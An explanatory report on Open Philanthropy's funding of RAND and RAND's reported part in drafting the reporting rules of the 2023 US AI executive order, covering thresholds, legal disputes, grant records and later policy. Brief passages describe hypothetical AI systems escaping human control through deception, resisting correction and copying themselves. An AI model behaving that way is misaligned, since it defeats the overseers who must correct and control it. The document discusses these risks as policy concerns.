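# Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND and RAND's part in the 2023 US executive order on AI

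## The people, the institutions and the order in brief

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on artificial intelligence. Among other things, it required companies building the largest AI models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Within weeks, the press reported that staff at RAND, a think tank in Santa Monica, California, had helped draft those requirements. Earlier that year, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker linked to the effective altruism movement, had given RAND $16 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. Critics saw RAND's involvement as a way for a private funder to influence federal AI policy, while defenders answered that RAND exists to give the government technical advice.

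The order covered far more than the part in dispute. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register and begins with eight principles. The first is safety and security, and the others concern competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. The argument about RAND is mostly about the safety provisions, especially those on what the order calls a "dual-use foundation model". This is a large general model, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control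 through deception. Evidence that RAND helped shape these provisions would not show who wrote the pages on labour or civil rights.

### RAND and how it advises government

The Air Force general Henry "Hap" Arnold created RAND in 1946 to preserve the country's technological edge after the Second World War. Two years later it became an independent nonprofit with help from a Ford Foundation grant, according to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners*, a 2020 article in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy. The Air Force remained its main client for years, and from the late 1960s RAND expanded into education, welfare, criminal justice and health.

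When Open Philanthropy made its gifts, RAND had nearly 2,000 staff and annual revenue of more than 350 million dollars. The Inside Philanthropy article put the federal share at about 83 per cent. RAND has grown since. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025 show a total of 556 million dollars, with 426 million from contracts and grants, 97 million from contributions, and the rest from investment gains and other income.

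The 16 million dollars in gifts was less than a twentieth of RAND's 2023 revenue, but at least about half of what foundations usually gave RAND in a year. The proportion is approximate because the 2020 article gives two inconsistent figures for foundation money: 21 million dollars, and 9 per cent of revenue, which would be 32 million.

Most of RAND's defence and homeland security work runs through four federally funded research and development centres. These are private organisations that depend on federal support and do research that neither the agencies nor the private sector can do as well alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that the law requires each centre to have a long-term strategic relationship with its sponsoring agency, partly so that the centre can recruit and keep technical experts. RAND runs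 one centre for the Air Force, one for the Army, one for the defence secretary's office and the rest of the military, and one for the Department of Homeland Security. The Technology and Security Policy Center, the RAND centre for AI and security policy that received one of Open Philanthropy's gifts by name, is not one of the four.

Usually, an agency commissions a study and RAND's researchers carry it out. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, a 2023 interview, Schneider asked Matheny how RAND stays independent under that arrangement. Matheny replied that the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results, and that perhaps a third of the time RAND persuades the sponsor to reframe the question.

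RAND also gives advice in quicker ways. Its staff testify to Congress, brief officials and run war games for them, and *About Arroyo*, RAND's page on its Army centre, lists short-term help on urgent problems as part of the centre's mission. It would not be unusual for a White House official to call a RAND researcher about a draft.

The source of the money matters more. The government chooses the question when it pays for research under a contract, whereas a discretionary gift is the chief executive's to allocate, so he can choose what to study. Matheny told Schneider that RAND had as much unconstrained money, in absolute terms, as its founders or his own previous research centre had, "or maybe even more". He credited foundations and some open-ended work for clients such as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. He also advertised a new Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, whose fellows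 would choose how to use about 80 per cent of their time and spend the rest on analysis for policymakers.

### Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and CSET

Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began as a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy has been called since November 2025, is formally separate from Good Ventures but describes itself in *Who We Are* as the foundation's "outsourced" staff. By the time it changed its name, it had helped the couple give away more than 4 billion dollars, for purposes including malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and campaigns to build more housing (Coefficient Giving 2025).

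Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, made the case that May in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using the three tests that Open Philanthropy applies to any cause.

- Importance: he put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at 10 per cent or more. He expected the results to be good on the whole but saw two routes to global catastrophe. People might misuse the technology, or a highly capable system might pursue a badly specified goal and resist correction.
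- Neglectedness: few researchers and almost no large private funders were working on those dangers.
- Tractability: this had been his biggest doubt. He had come to think that useful technical work was already possible, and more tentatively that there was room for policy analysis too.

In the essay, Karnofsky wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to work out how governments should respond to advanced AI, which is roughly what RAND later set out to do. He also warned that publicity about AI risk could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation. Both points bear on the later dispute because they show that the funder's interest in policy and its worry about bad regulation were public seven years before the order.

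Coefficient Giving's reasoning has changed little. It argues that AI companies collect the rewards of moving fast while other people bear much of the risk, so the market supplies too little safety work and philanthropy should supply more. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

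Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out which ways of doing good achieve the most, and who direct their money or careers accordingly. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI and pandemics, while other parts focus on global health or animals. Open Philanthropy's tie to the movement is public. Tuna wrote in *Learning to be an effective altruist* that she hoped Good Ventures' approach would strengthen the movement, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the effective altruism community among the causes the couple's money had supported when it reported the change of name.

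The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and national security. Matheny founded it, and Open Philanthropy funded it in its early years.

### How the White House writes an executive order

An executive order needs no vote in Congress, but it must rest on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the reporting requirements.

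White House staff write executive orders and send drafts to the departments that will have to carry them out, which return comments and objections. The formal review process dates from an order that President Kennedy signed in 1962. The draft goes to the White House budget office, then to the attorney general, whose lawyers check its form and legality, then to the Office of the Federal Register, and finally to the president. For the AI order, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the White House effort, and Ben Buchanan, the special adviser on AI, worked closely on the text.

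The staff may consult outsiders when drafting an order, and on a technical subject they have good reason to. Companies, academics, advocacy groups and think tanks send memos, join calls and sometimes offer wording, but the public sees little of this. An agency writing a regulation must usually publish a proposal and collect comments in an open file, whereas a president drafting an order has no such duty. The drafts and the emails about them are presidential records, which the public cannot request until five years after a president leaves office, or January 2030 for Biden. The law allows some confidential advice to stay closed for up to twelve years. Until the records open, evidence of who wrote which sentence must come from people who took part and documents from outside the White House.

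### Chronology

- 7 June 2022: RAND (2022) announces that Matheny, who had recently led White House policy on technology and national security, will be its next chief executive.
- 5 July 2022: Matheny takes up the post.
- 8 March 2023: Matheny testifies on AI before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.
- During 2023: Open Philanthropy gives RAND 16 million dollars to spend at Matheny's discretion.
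- 21 July 2023: seven AI companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them, make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 November 2023: the Federal Register publishes it.
- December 2023: Politico reports that RAND staff helped to draft the order's reporting requirements.
- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump rescinds the order on the first day of his second term.

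### Three claims that need different evidence

The dispute conflates three claims: that RAND staff helped draft the order, that Open Philanthropy's gifts paid for their help, and that Open Philanthropy steered what the order said. Any of them could be true while another is false.

Saying that RAND staff "helped to draft" the order could mean that they answered a technical question, commented on a draft, suggested a number or wrote a whole provision, which are very different degrees of influence. The best evidence of what they did would be drafts with RAND's comments on them, followed by the account of someone who took part. A resemblance between RAND's public proposals and the final text is weaker evidence, because White House staff could have read Matheny's testimony without ever speaking to him, and both he and they could have drawn on ideas already common among AI policy researchers.

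Records of the time RAND staff spent on the order, and of the account that covered it, would largely settle whether the gifts paid for the help. RAND has to know which project each cost belongs to because federal auditors can examine the costs it charges to government contracts. The dates of the gifts would also help, since a gift that arrived after the work was finished could not have prompted it.

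Even complete records might not settle what the gift paid for. If it covered a researcher's salary for a year, and she spent two afternoons of that year on the phone to the White House, a critic would say that Open Philanthropy paid for the advice, while a defender would say that it paid for a researcher, who then did what RAND researchers do.

Steering is the most serious charge and the hardest to establish. Establishing it would take evidence of a condition attached to the gifts, a message from the funder to RAND or the White House about what the order should contain, or a change in RAND's advice to please the funder. The lack of written conditions is only mildly reassuring, because a funder can get much of what it wants by choosing a recipient who already agrees with it. Karnofsky came close to describing that method in 2016, when he wrote that patient philanthropy means backing groups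 "based largely on their leadership and mission, rather than immediate plans for impact". Choosing a like-minded leader is a form of influence, though it is different from telling him what to write.

The concerns that the order shares with Open Philanthropy are weak evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced it. Both the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and Karnofsky's essay cover misuse by people and escape from human control. But by 2023 those worries had spread far beyond Open Philanthropy's grantees. In May of that year, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Stronger evidence would be a provision that Open Philanthropy wanted and that RAND had not previously favoured but then took to the White House.

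## What the order required AI developers to report, and how long it lasted

The reporting requirements that RAND staff reportedly helped to draft fit on one of the order's 36 pages. They are the first two parts of section 4.2. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing the largest AI models or showed an intent to, and from anyone who possessed, built or acquired a very large computing cluster (AI chips networked in one place so that they can train one model). The rest of section 4.2 deals with foreign customers of American cloud companies and relies on a different law.

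### What companies had to report

Under the text in the Federal Register, model developers had to keep the government informed "on an ongoing basis" about:

- Training: any current or planned work to train or develop a dual-use foundation model, including how the company protected the training process against sophisticated attackers.
- Model weights: who owned and held them, and what physical and digital security protected them. Weights are a model's learned parameters, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.
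- Red-team tests: the results of exercises in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities in a model, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until the guidance was ready, companies that had run red-team tests on any of four dangers had to report the results. The tests covered whether a model could do the following: help non-state groups obtain or use biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself.

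Cluster owners had the simpler duty of reporting that a cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The requirement applied to individuals and organisations of every kind, so it could have covered a university or a cloud provider that trained no models of its own.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k) also requires that the model learn from broad data, which it generally does through self-supervision (learning from raw material such as text, without labels added by people). A model that is not yet dangerous still counts if someone could easily modify it to be. Safeguards do not exempt a model, because users may find ways around them.

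A developer cannot check most of that before training starts, but it can estimate how much computation the training will use, and the order sets its thresholds in those terms.

### The thresholds in chips and days

The order left the permanent thresholds to the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. It set three interim thresholds to apply until then. Similar thresholds appear in RAND's testimony to Congress.

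| What the order measured | Interim threshold | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Training of any model | More than 10^26 operations in total | 10,000 chips for 289 days |
| Training of a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in total | 100 chips for 29 days |
| Computing cluster | Theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits a second | 100,000 chips |

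An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The training thresholds count all the operations in a run, however long it takes, while the cluster threshold is a number of operations per second.

The equivalents in the table assume a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, so the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second equals 100,000 chips. A cluster of 10,000 such chips has a theoretical speed of 10^19 operations a second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If the run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, it performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second and takes 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10^26 operations. With 100,000 chips it would take about 29 days.

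A company could therefore cross one threshold without crossing the other. The owner of the 10,000-chip cluster would not have to report the cluster, which has only a tenth of the capacity that triggers reporting, but a company that trained a model on it for ten months would have to report the model. The owner of a 100,000-chip cluster would have to report it even before training anything.

The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold also depends on how their speed is measured, which the order did not specify. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, as 1,979 trillion operations a second, so about 50,000 of them would reach the threshold. Nvidia's figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Without it, the chip is about half as fast.

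The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, and a university laboratory with 100 chips could reach it in a month. The threshold also fit awkwardly with the definition in section 3(k), because a model trained only on protein or DNA sequences may be neither very large nor useful across many contexts. The interim rule still covered "any model" above that threshold.

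All three thresholds measure what goes into a model or a cluster, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers can get more ability from the same amount of computing, and a specialised model can be dangerous even if it is small. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, questioned the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The advantage of such thresholds is that a company can calculate in advance whether it will cross them, and an official can check the calculation.

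### Reporting was not licensing

The order required companies to report, but not to get a licence. Section 4.2 set no waiting period and gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or block a release. A company whose tests found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon met its duty under the section by telling the government what it had found and what it had done about it.

Officials sometimes described the requirement in stronger terms. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told the press that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public" (Mintz, *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones*, 2024). Early reports might have given officials that knowledge and a chance to persuade a company to delay a release, but they gave officials no power to require a delay.

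The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after the order, tested models before release under agreements with two developers. This testing was also separate from section 4.2.

The order also called for advice on measures beyond reporting. Section 4.4 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" models that could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Section 4.6 required a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download. Critics who feared that reporting would lead to licensing could reasonably cite these sections, although neither imposed any duty on developers.

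### Foreign cloud customers and gene synthesis

The know-your-customer rules in section 4.2 addressed a gap in the reporting scheme. A foreign group could train a powerful model without owning any chips by renting them from an American cloud company. Biden directed Commerce to propose regulations under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign dealings during a declared national emergency. The order relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

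The regulations would require cloud companies to tell Commerce when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to identify the customer. Cloud companies would also have to ensure that foreign resellers of their services checked their customers' identities. The resellers would need to keep names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses customers logged in from. A cloud company could not supply a reseller that refused to report foreign training runs.

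The interim test for these reports was narrower than the one for developers. A training run had to use more than 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A foreign customer's ten-month training run on a separate cluster of 10,000 chips would not have met this test.

These requirements did not bind cloud companies until Commerce issued final regulations. In January 2024, the White House announced that Commerce had proposed the rule on foreign training runs (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, 2024).

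Section 4.4 turned to biological weapons, and in particular to companies that make genetic material to order. Researchers routinely buy DNA this way, but someone could also order pieces of a dangerous virus. Gene synthesis screening means checking orders for dangerous sequences and suspicious buyers. The order set out a plan for spreading the practice:

1. Within 180 days, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would write a framework for screening. It would cover how to identify dangerous sequences, how to check customers and how to report suspicious activity.
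2. NIST would work with the industry on technical standards, including security for the databases of dangerous sequences.
3. Within 180 days of the framework, federal agencies that fund life-science research would require the researchers they fund to buy only from suppliers that followed it.
4. The Department of Homeland Security would test whether the screening worked and report on the results each year.

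Suppliers had no direct legal duty to screen, but those that refused would lose the business of federally funded researchers, which could be a strong incentive in a market that depends heavily on research. The same section ordered a National Academies study of how AI could increase or reduce biological risks. These provisions matter to the dispute over RAND because part of the effective altruism movement prioritizes pandemics as well as AI.

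### Could the president use the Defense Production Act this way?

Section 4.2 invokes the Defense Production Act without specifying which power it relies on. Commerce later identified the power as section 705 in its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). That section allows the president to require information and reports from any person when he needs them to administer the Act, specifically including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

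Biden used only the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act. This is much milder than the Act's best-known power, in Title I, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and make companies accept contracts (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

Republicans objected even to the reporting requirement. At a hearing in March 2024 (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024), the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, asked what the reports had to do with defence production. She argued that the new powers had no natural end, because the country was not at war and AI was not going away. She cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who held that the Act allows a president to promote production but not to act as a gatekeeper for a new technology. In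 a statement on the letter, the Utah Attorney General distinguished ordering materials for military defence, which the Act permits, from supervising the development of AI. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, defended the order as a balance between innovation and risk, but did not address the legal question in his opening statement.

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, made the legal case in more detail. Mehra accepted that the information power is broadly worded, but argued that the president may use it only to carry out the Act, which is about ensuring the country has the goods and services it needs for national defence. Past presidents had used it for weapons, energy, minerals and medical supplies. AI was not in short supply, and the reports seemed to her better suited to planning future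 regulation than to securing any particular product.

Mehra also drew on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a decision about a different executive order, in which the judges looked for a clear connection between the order and the purpose of the law it relied on. She added that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to read a law as granting a power of great economic or political importance unless it does so clearly.

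Commerce answered that defence manufacturers already depended on AI to manoeuvre aircraft, process signals from radar and satellites, and respond to cyberattacks. To keep these manufacturers supplied, it said, the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable models, whether the models were reliable, whether an enemy could steal or disable them, and how an adversary might use them.

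That answer is stronger than Mehra allows. She lists content labelling, fraud and discrimination among the purposes of the reports, but her quotations on those subjects come from the order's opening sections, which cover the whole document. The stated purpose of Section 4.2 is the supply of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. The objection is stronger on scope. A reporting duty that has no end date and applies to companies whether or not they sell anything to the military looks more like ordinary regulation than a study of the defence industry. Mehra thought that a narrower order, requiring companies to disclose security weaknesses that foreign adversaries could exploit, would probably be lawful.

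Citing John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, Mace also warned that a government list of the largest clusters and their locations would give foreign hackers a list of targets. Commerce promised to keep the reports confidential, as the Act requires, but that would not stop hackers from stealing them.

Trump rescinded the order before any court had ruled on these arguments. In February 2026 his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the same Act to make the AI company Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and pointed out that this would be far more coercive than the reporting requirement Republicans had called overreach. Biden's use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not apply to AI at all.

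### From the first survey to the rescission

Commerce began collecting reports on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, described the survey that month as requiring companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have Warn US Government*. Her description was too broad, because the order's threshold covered only the very largest training runs.

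By October 2024, companies had given the Commerce Department red-team test results, plans to train powerful models and details of large computing clusters, according to its *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department did not publish the reports or name the companies.

The order called for continuing information, which a one-off survey could not provide, so on 11 September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent rule. Companies would notify it every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The Bureau estimated that complying would take all new respondents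 a combined 5,000 hours a year.

The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold and left biological models to a separate survey. It changed the definition of a cluster in three ways:

- The minimum network speed rose from 100 to 300 gigabits a second.
- The chips no longer had to be in a single data centre.
- Companies would calculate capacity without sparsity, which settled the ambiguity over chip speeds.

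It also added a fourth subject for reports, "other information" on the safety and reliability of models or on risks to national security. The Bureau presented this as a requirement of section 4.2, but the order lists only three subjects. The addition would have given officials much more freedom in what to ask.

There is little public evidence that a finished model crossed the 10^26 threshold while the order was in force. In its September 2024 proposal, the Bureau wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing an April survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI. One or two models may already have crossed it by then, and a company could have finished one in the order's last four months.

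Companies may well have reported plans for training runs above the reporting threshold. Commerce confirmed that it had received training plans, but not how large the runs would be. Companies also reported clusters that could train powerful models. This suggests that at least one met the threshold for clusters, since smaller ones did not have to be reported, but a company might have included a smaller one in its answer to the survey.

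The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. This range is strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. The Bureau may have chosen it to avoid revealing what companies had reported in confidence.

On 20 January 2025, Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148, which removed the instruction on which the proposed quarterly reporting rule was based. The reporting requirement in section 4.2 had been in operation for just under a year, and its known result was confidential reports from a small number of AI developers.

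### State laws and the 2026 order

The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order ended. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, uses it to define a frontier model, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The California law goes further than section 4.2 by requiring major developers, since the start of 2026, to explain publicly how they would reduce potentially catastrophic risks from their most advanced models (Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025).

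In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to block state AI laws. Trump then asked Congress to try again, and in December he signed an executive order meant to counter the state laws.

Federal policy partly returned to the 2023 order's approach in 2026, as new models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a scheme under which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Information reported that the White House had earlier considered up to 90 days.

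Under the 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of what they can do in cyberattacks rather than a computing threshold. The scheme also gives officials the chance to examine a model themselves, which section 4.2 never did, but developers do not have to take part. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a client guide from the law firm WilmerHale, confirms that the order contains no licensing, no mandatory safety testing and no government veto over a release.

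Under section 3(c) of the 2026 order, nothing in the section authorises the government to require a licence or advance approval for a new model. That rules out licensing under this scheme, but Congress could still create a licence, or an official could rely on some other power. The administration has already gone beyond voluntary cooperation at least once. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which section 4.2 of Biden's order would not have allowed.

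## What the grant records show about Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy gave RAND the $16 million at the centre of the dispute in two gifts, $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. It kept giving after that. By May 2025 it had made six gifts to RAND for work on AI and other emerging technology, worth $32 million in all. It gave another $24 million for biosecurity and for a project that tests AI models.

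| Award date | Amount | Stated use | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training programme; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; research fund; Pardee RAND Graduate School; new China research centre | Luke Muehlhauser |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
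| July 2024 (inferred) | $5 million | Several emerging technology initiatives | Not named in the grants list |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Trevor Levin |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project that tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Not named in the grants list |
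| Uncertain | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |

Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, Levin worked on its AI governance and policy team, and Snyder-Beattie led its biosecurity work. Matheny could spend the first six gifts and the biosecurity gift at his discretion, while the Canary gift was for a named project.

The July 2024 date for the $5 million gift is an inference. Open Philanthropy's page on the October 2023 gift, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, lists it under 2024. Open Philanthropy's note on the August 2024 gift and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* both refer back to "July 2024 support".

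The Canary gift appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), which copies Coefficient Giving's grants list. The funder's new name also appears in RAND's *How We're Funded*, a list of donors for the year to September 2025. RAND lists an unrestricted gift from the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages giving funds for other donors, "as recommended by Coefficient Giving". This gift may be one of the 2025 gifts in the table under another label. Its route through the Trust also means that Good Ventures' tax returns may no longer include everything the funder gives RAND.

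### Payments in the tax filings

Good Ventures has paid for many of the gifts that Open Philanthropy recommended. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a funding profile based on US tax filings, lists nine payments from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024, worth $39.3 million. Four of them match gifts in the table to the dollar: $5.5 million and $10.5 million in 2023, and $2.5 million and $5 million in 2024. The other five have no obvious match:

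- 2023: $10 million and $666,667.
- 2024: $2.5 million, $2 million and $666,667.

Some of these payments are probably instalments. The $10 million could be the first part of the biosecurity gift, and $2 million is a third of what Open Philanthropy gave for the Technology and Security Policy Center. But Good Ventures described all nine payments as "general support", so matching payments to gifts is guesswork.

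On these figures, Good Ventures paid RAND about $26.7 million in 2023, two-thirds more than the $16 million usually cited. If the extra $10 million was for biosecurity, the usual figure omits funding for a subject that the order also covered, in its provisions on gene synthesis screening. Open Philanthropy said the biosecurity gift was for policy and technical research on pandemic preparedness, and for training people to work in the field. Both sets of gifts are therefore relevant to whether the funder's money shaped the order.

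### How a discretionary gift differs from a project grant

Moskovitz and Tuna's money had reached RAND before Matheny did, on very different terms. In July 2014 Good Ventures gave RAND $103,000 for a report on legalising marijuana in Vermont. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains how the grant came about:

1. Vermont passed a law in May 2014 requiring a report on the consequences of legalisation, but set aside no money for it. An official later found $20,000.
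2. Beau Kilmer, the RAND researcher who would lead the work, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. He looked for money from other foundations and failed to find it.
3. RAND sent a proposal, and Good Ventures agreed to pay the missing $103,000.
4. RAND had to finish by 15 January 2015, the deadline in the law.
5. After RAND published the report, the funder's staff interviewed Kilmer and looked at the press coverage.

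The staff also recorded their doubts. They found RAND's rates fairly high and noted that Vermont would get some report without the grant, though probably from less experienced researchers.

A donor who makes a project grant like this one knows the subject, lead author, budget and deadline before paying. The researchers should still be free to reach their own conclusions, but the donor has decided what they will study.

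Matheny decides how to spend a discretionary gift. He can start a programme, hire people or change his mind about either without asking Open Philanthropy to approve a new proposal. Open Philanthropy still decides whom it gives to, how much it gives and whether it gives again. It made six emerging technology gifts in just over two years, and it could have stopped after any of them. A chief executive who hopes for another gift has a reason to spend the current one in ways the donor will like, even if nobody tells him to.

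The gifts were also less open-ended than the word "discretionary" suggests. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* gives the purpose of the April 2023 gift as "To support fellowships and research on emerging technology". Open Philanthropy counted the gift as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Its staff knew Matheny's plans by the time they published their description, and they may well have known before they recommended the gift. The public record does not show whether he only told them his plans or developed the plans with them. Joint planning alone would not show that Open Philanthropy had any say in what RAND told the White House.

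### The reason for the gifts and what they paid for

Open Philanthropy said it made the April 2023 gift because it had been "impressed with Matheny’s past work on technology and security" at IARPA (which funds research for the US intelligence agencies), CSET, and the White House. It added that RAND was in a good position to use the money. It gave the same reason, almost word for word, for the $2.5 million gift a year later.

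This fits the approach Karnofsky described in 2016 of backing groups for their leaders, and Open Philanthropy had already seen what Matheny did with its money at CSET. Open Philanthropy did not say how much its choice rested on his record and how much on a shared view of the risks.

Open Philanthropy published only a few sentences explaining the 2023 gifts, which is short for the amount involved and leaves outsiders with little information. The April gift was more than 50 times the size of the Vermont grant, and the October gift more than 100 times. For the Vermont grant, Open Philanthropy published its view of the risks, the likely value of the report and what would happen without the money. The difference is partly due to the form of the 2023 gifts, because a donor cannot assess a project that the recipient has yet to design.

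Matheny put the money into programmes of quite different kinds.

The April 2023 gift was to launch what Open Philanthropy described only as a "technology policy training program". This is probably the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, whose analysis for policymakers could have included work for the White House.

**The research fund** was meant to produce information that policymakers needed for decisions about emerging technology and security. Of all the stated uses, this comes closest to advising on an executive order. But the description would cover a study of chip exports unrelated to the order as well as a memo on how to measure the computing power behind an AI model.

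When the October 2023 gift arrived, Matheny added two uses for Open Philanthropy's money. One was the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which trains policy analysts, and the other was a new centre for the study of China. RAND now has a China research centre under Jude Blanchette. Some of the work at the school and the centre may concern AI, but neither exists mainly for that purpose.

Open Philanthropy did not publish how much went to each. An unknown part of the $16 million went to activities that had little to do with AI policy, so critics who treat the whole sum as money for AI advice probably overstate the amount.

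### The Technology and Security Policy Center

According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, the first gift that names the centre came in August 2024, almost ten months after Biden signed the order. The centre must have existed in some form by then, but its exact starting date is harder to establish.

RAND describes the centre as one of the first two in its Global and Emerging Risks division, alongside the Meselson Center. RAND (2024) says it created the division during its latest fundraising campaign, which began in March 2020 and had raised more than $466 million by November 2024. The division could therefore have been created at any time in a period of more than four years. SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a speaker's biography, lists Alstott as the founding director but gives no start date.

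The 2023 gifts may have helped to create the centre, though neither named it. The fellowship had almost the same name as the centre, and Matheny may have started with fellows and a research fund, then created the centre to house them permanently. That would be a natural sequence, but without RAND's internal budgets it is a guess.

The centre's dependence on Open Philanthropy is just as hard to measure, because the centre's total budget is unknown and only the $6 million contribution is on record. The centre also had other donors. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* records about $1 million in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn has long given money to reduce risks from AI, so his support made the centre less dependent on one donor but did not bring in a very different point of view.

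The centre's work now continues in the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology. RAND says its donors support much of that centre's research, and that RAND itself initiates much of it. RAND's list of supporters for the wider division includes Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Li Lu Humanitarian Foundation and more than a dozen others. Several, including Longview and Founders Pledge, have ties to effective altruism.

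### How large were the gifts?

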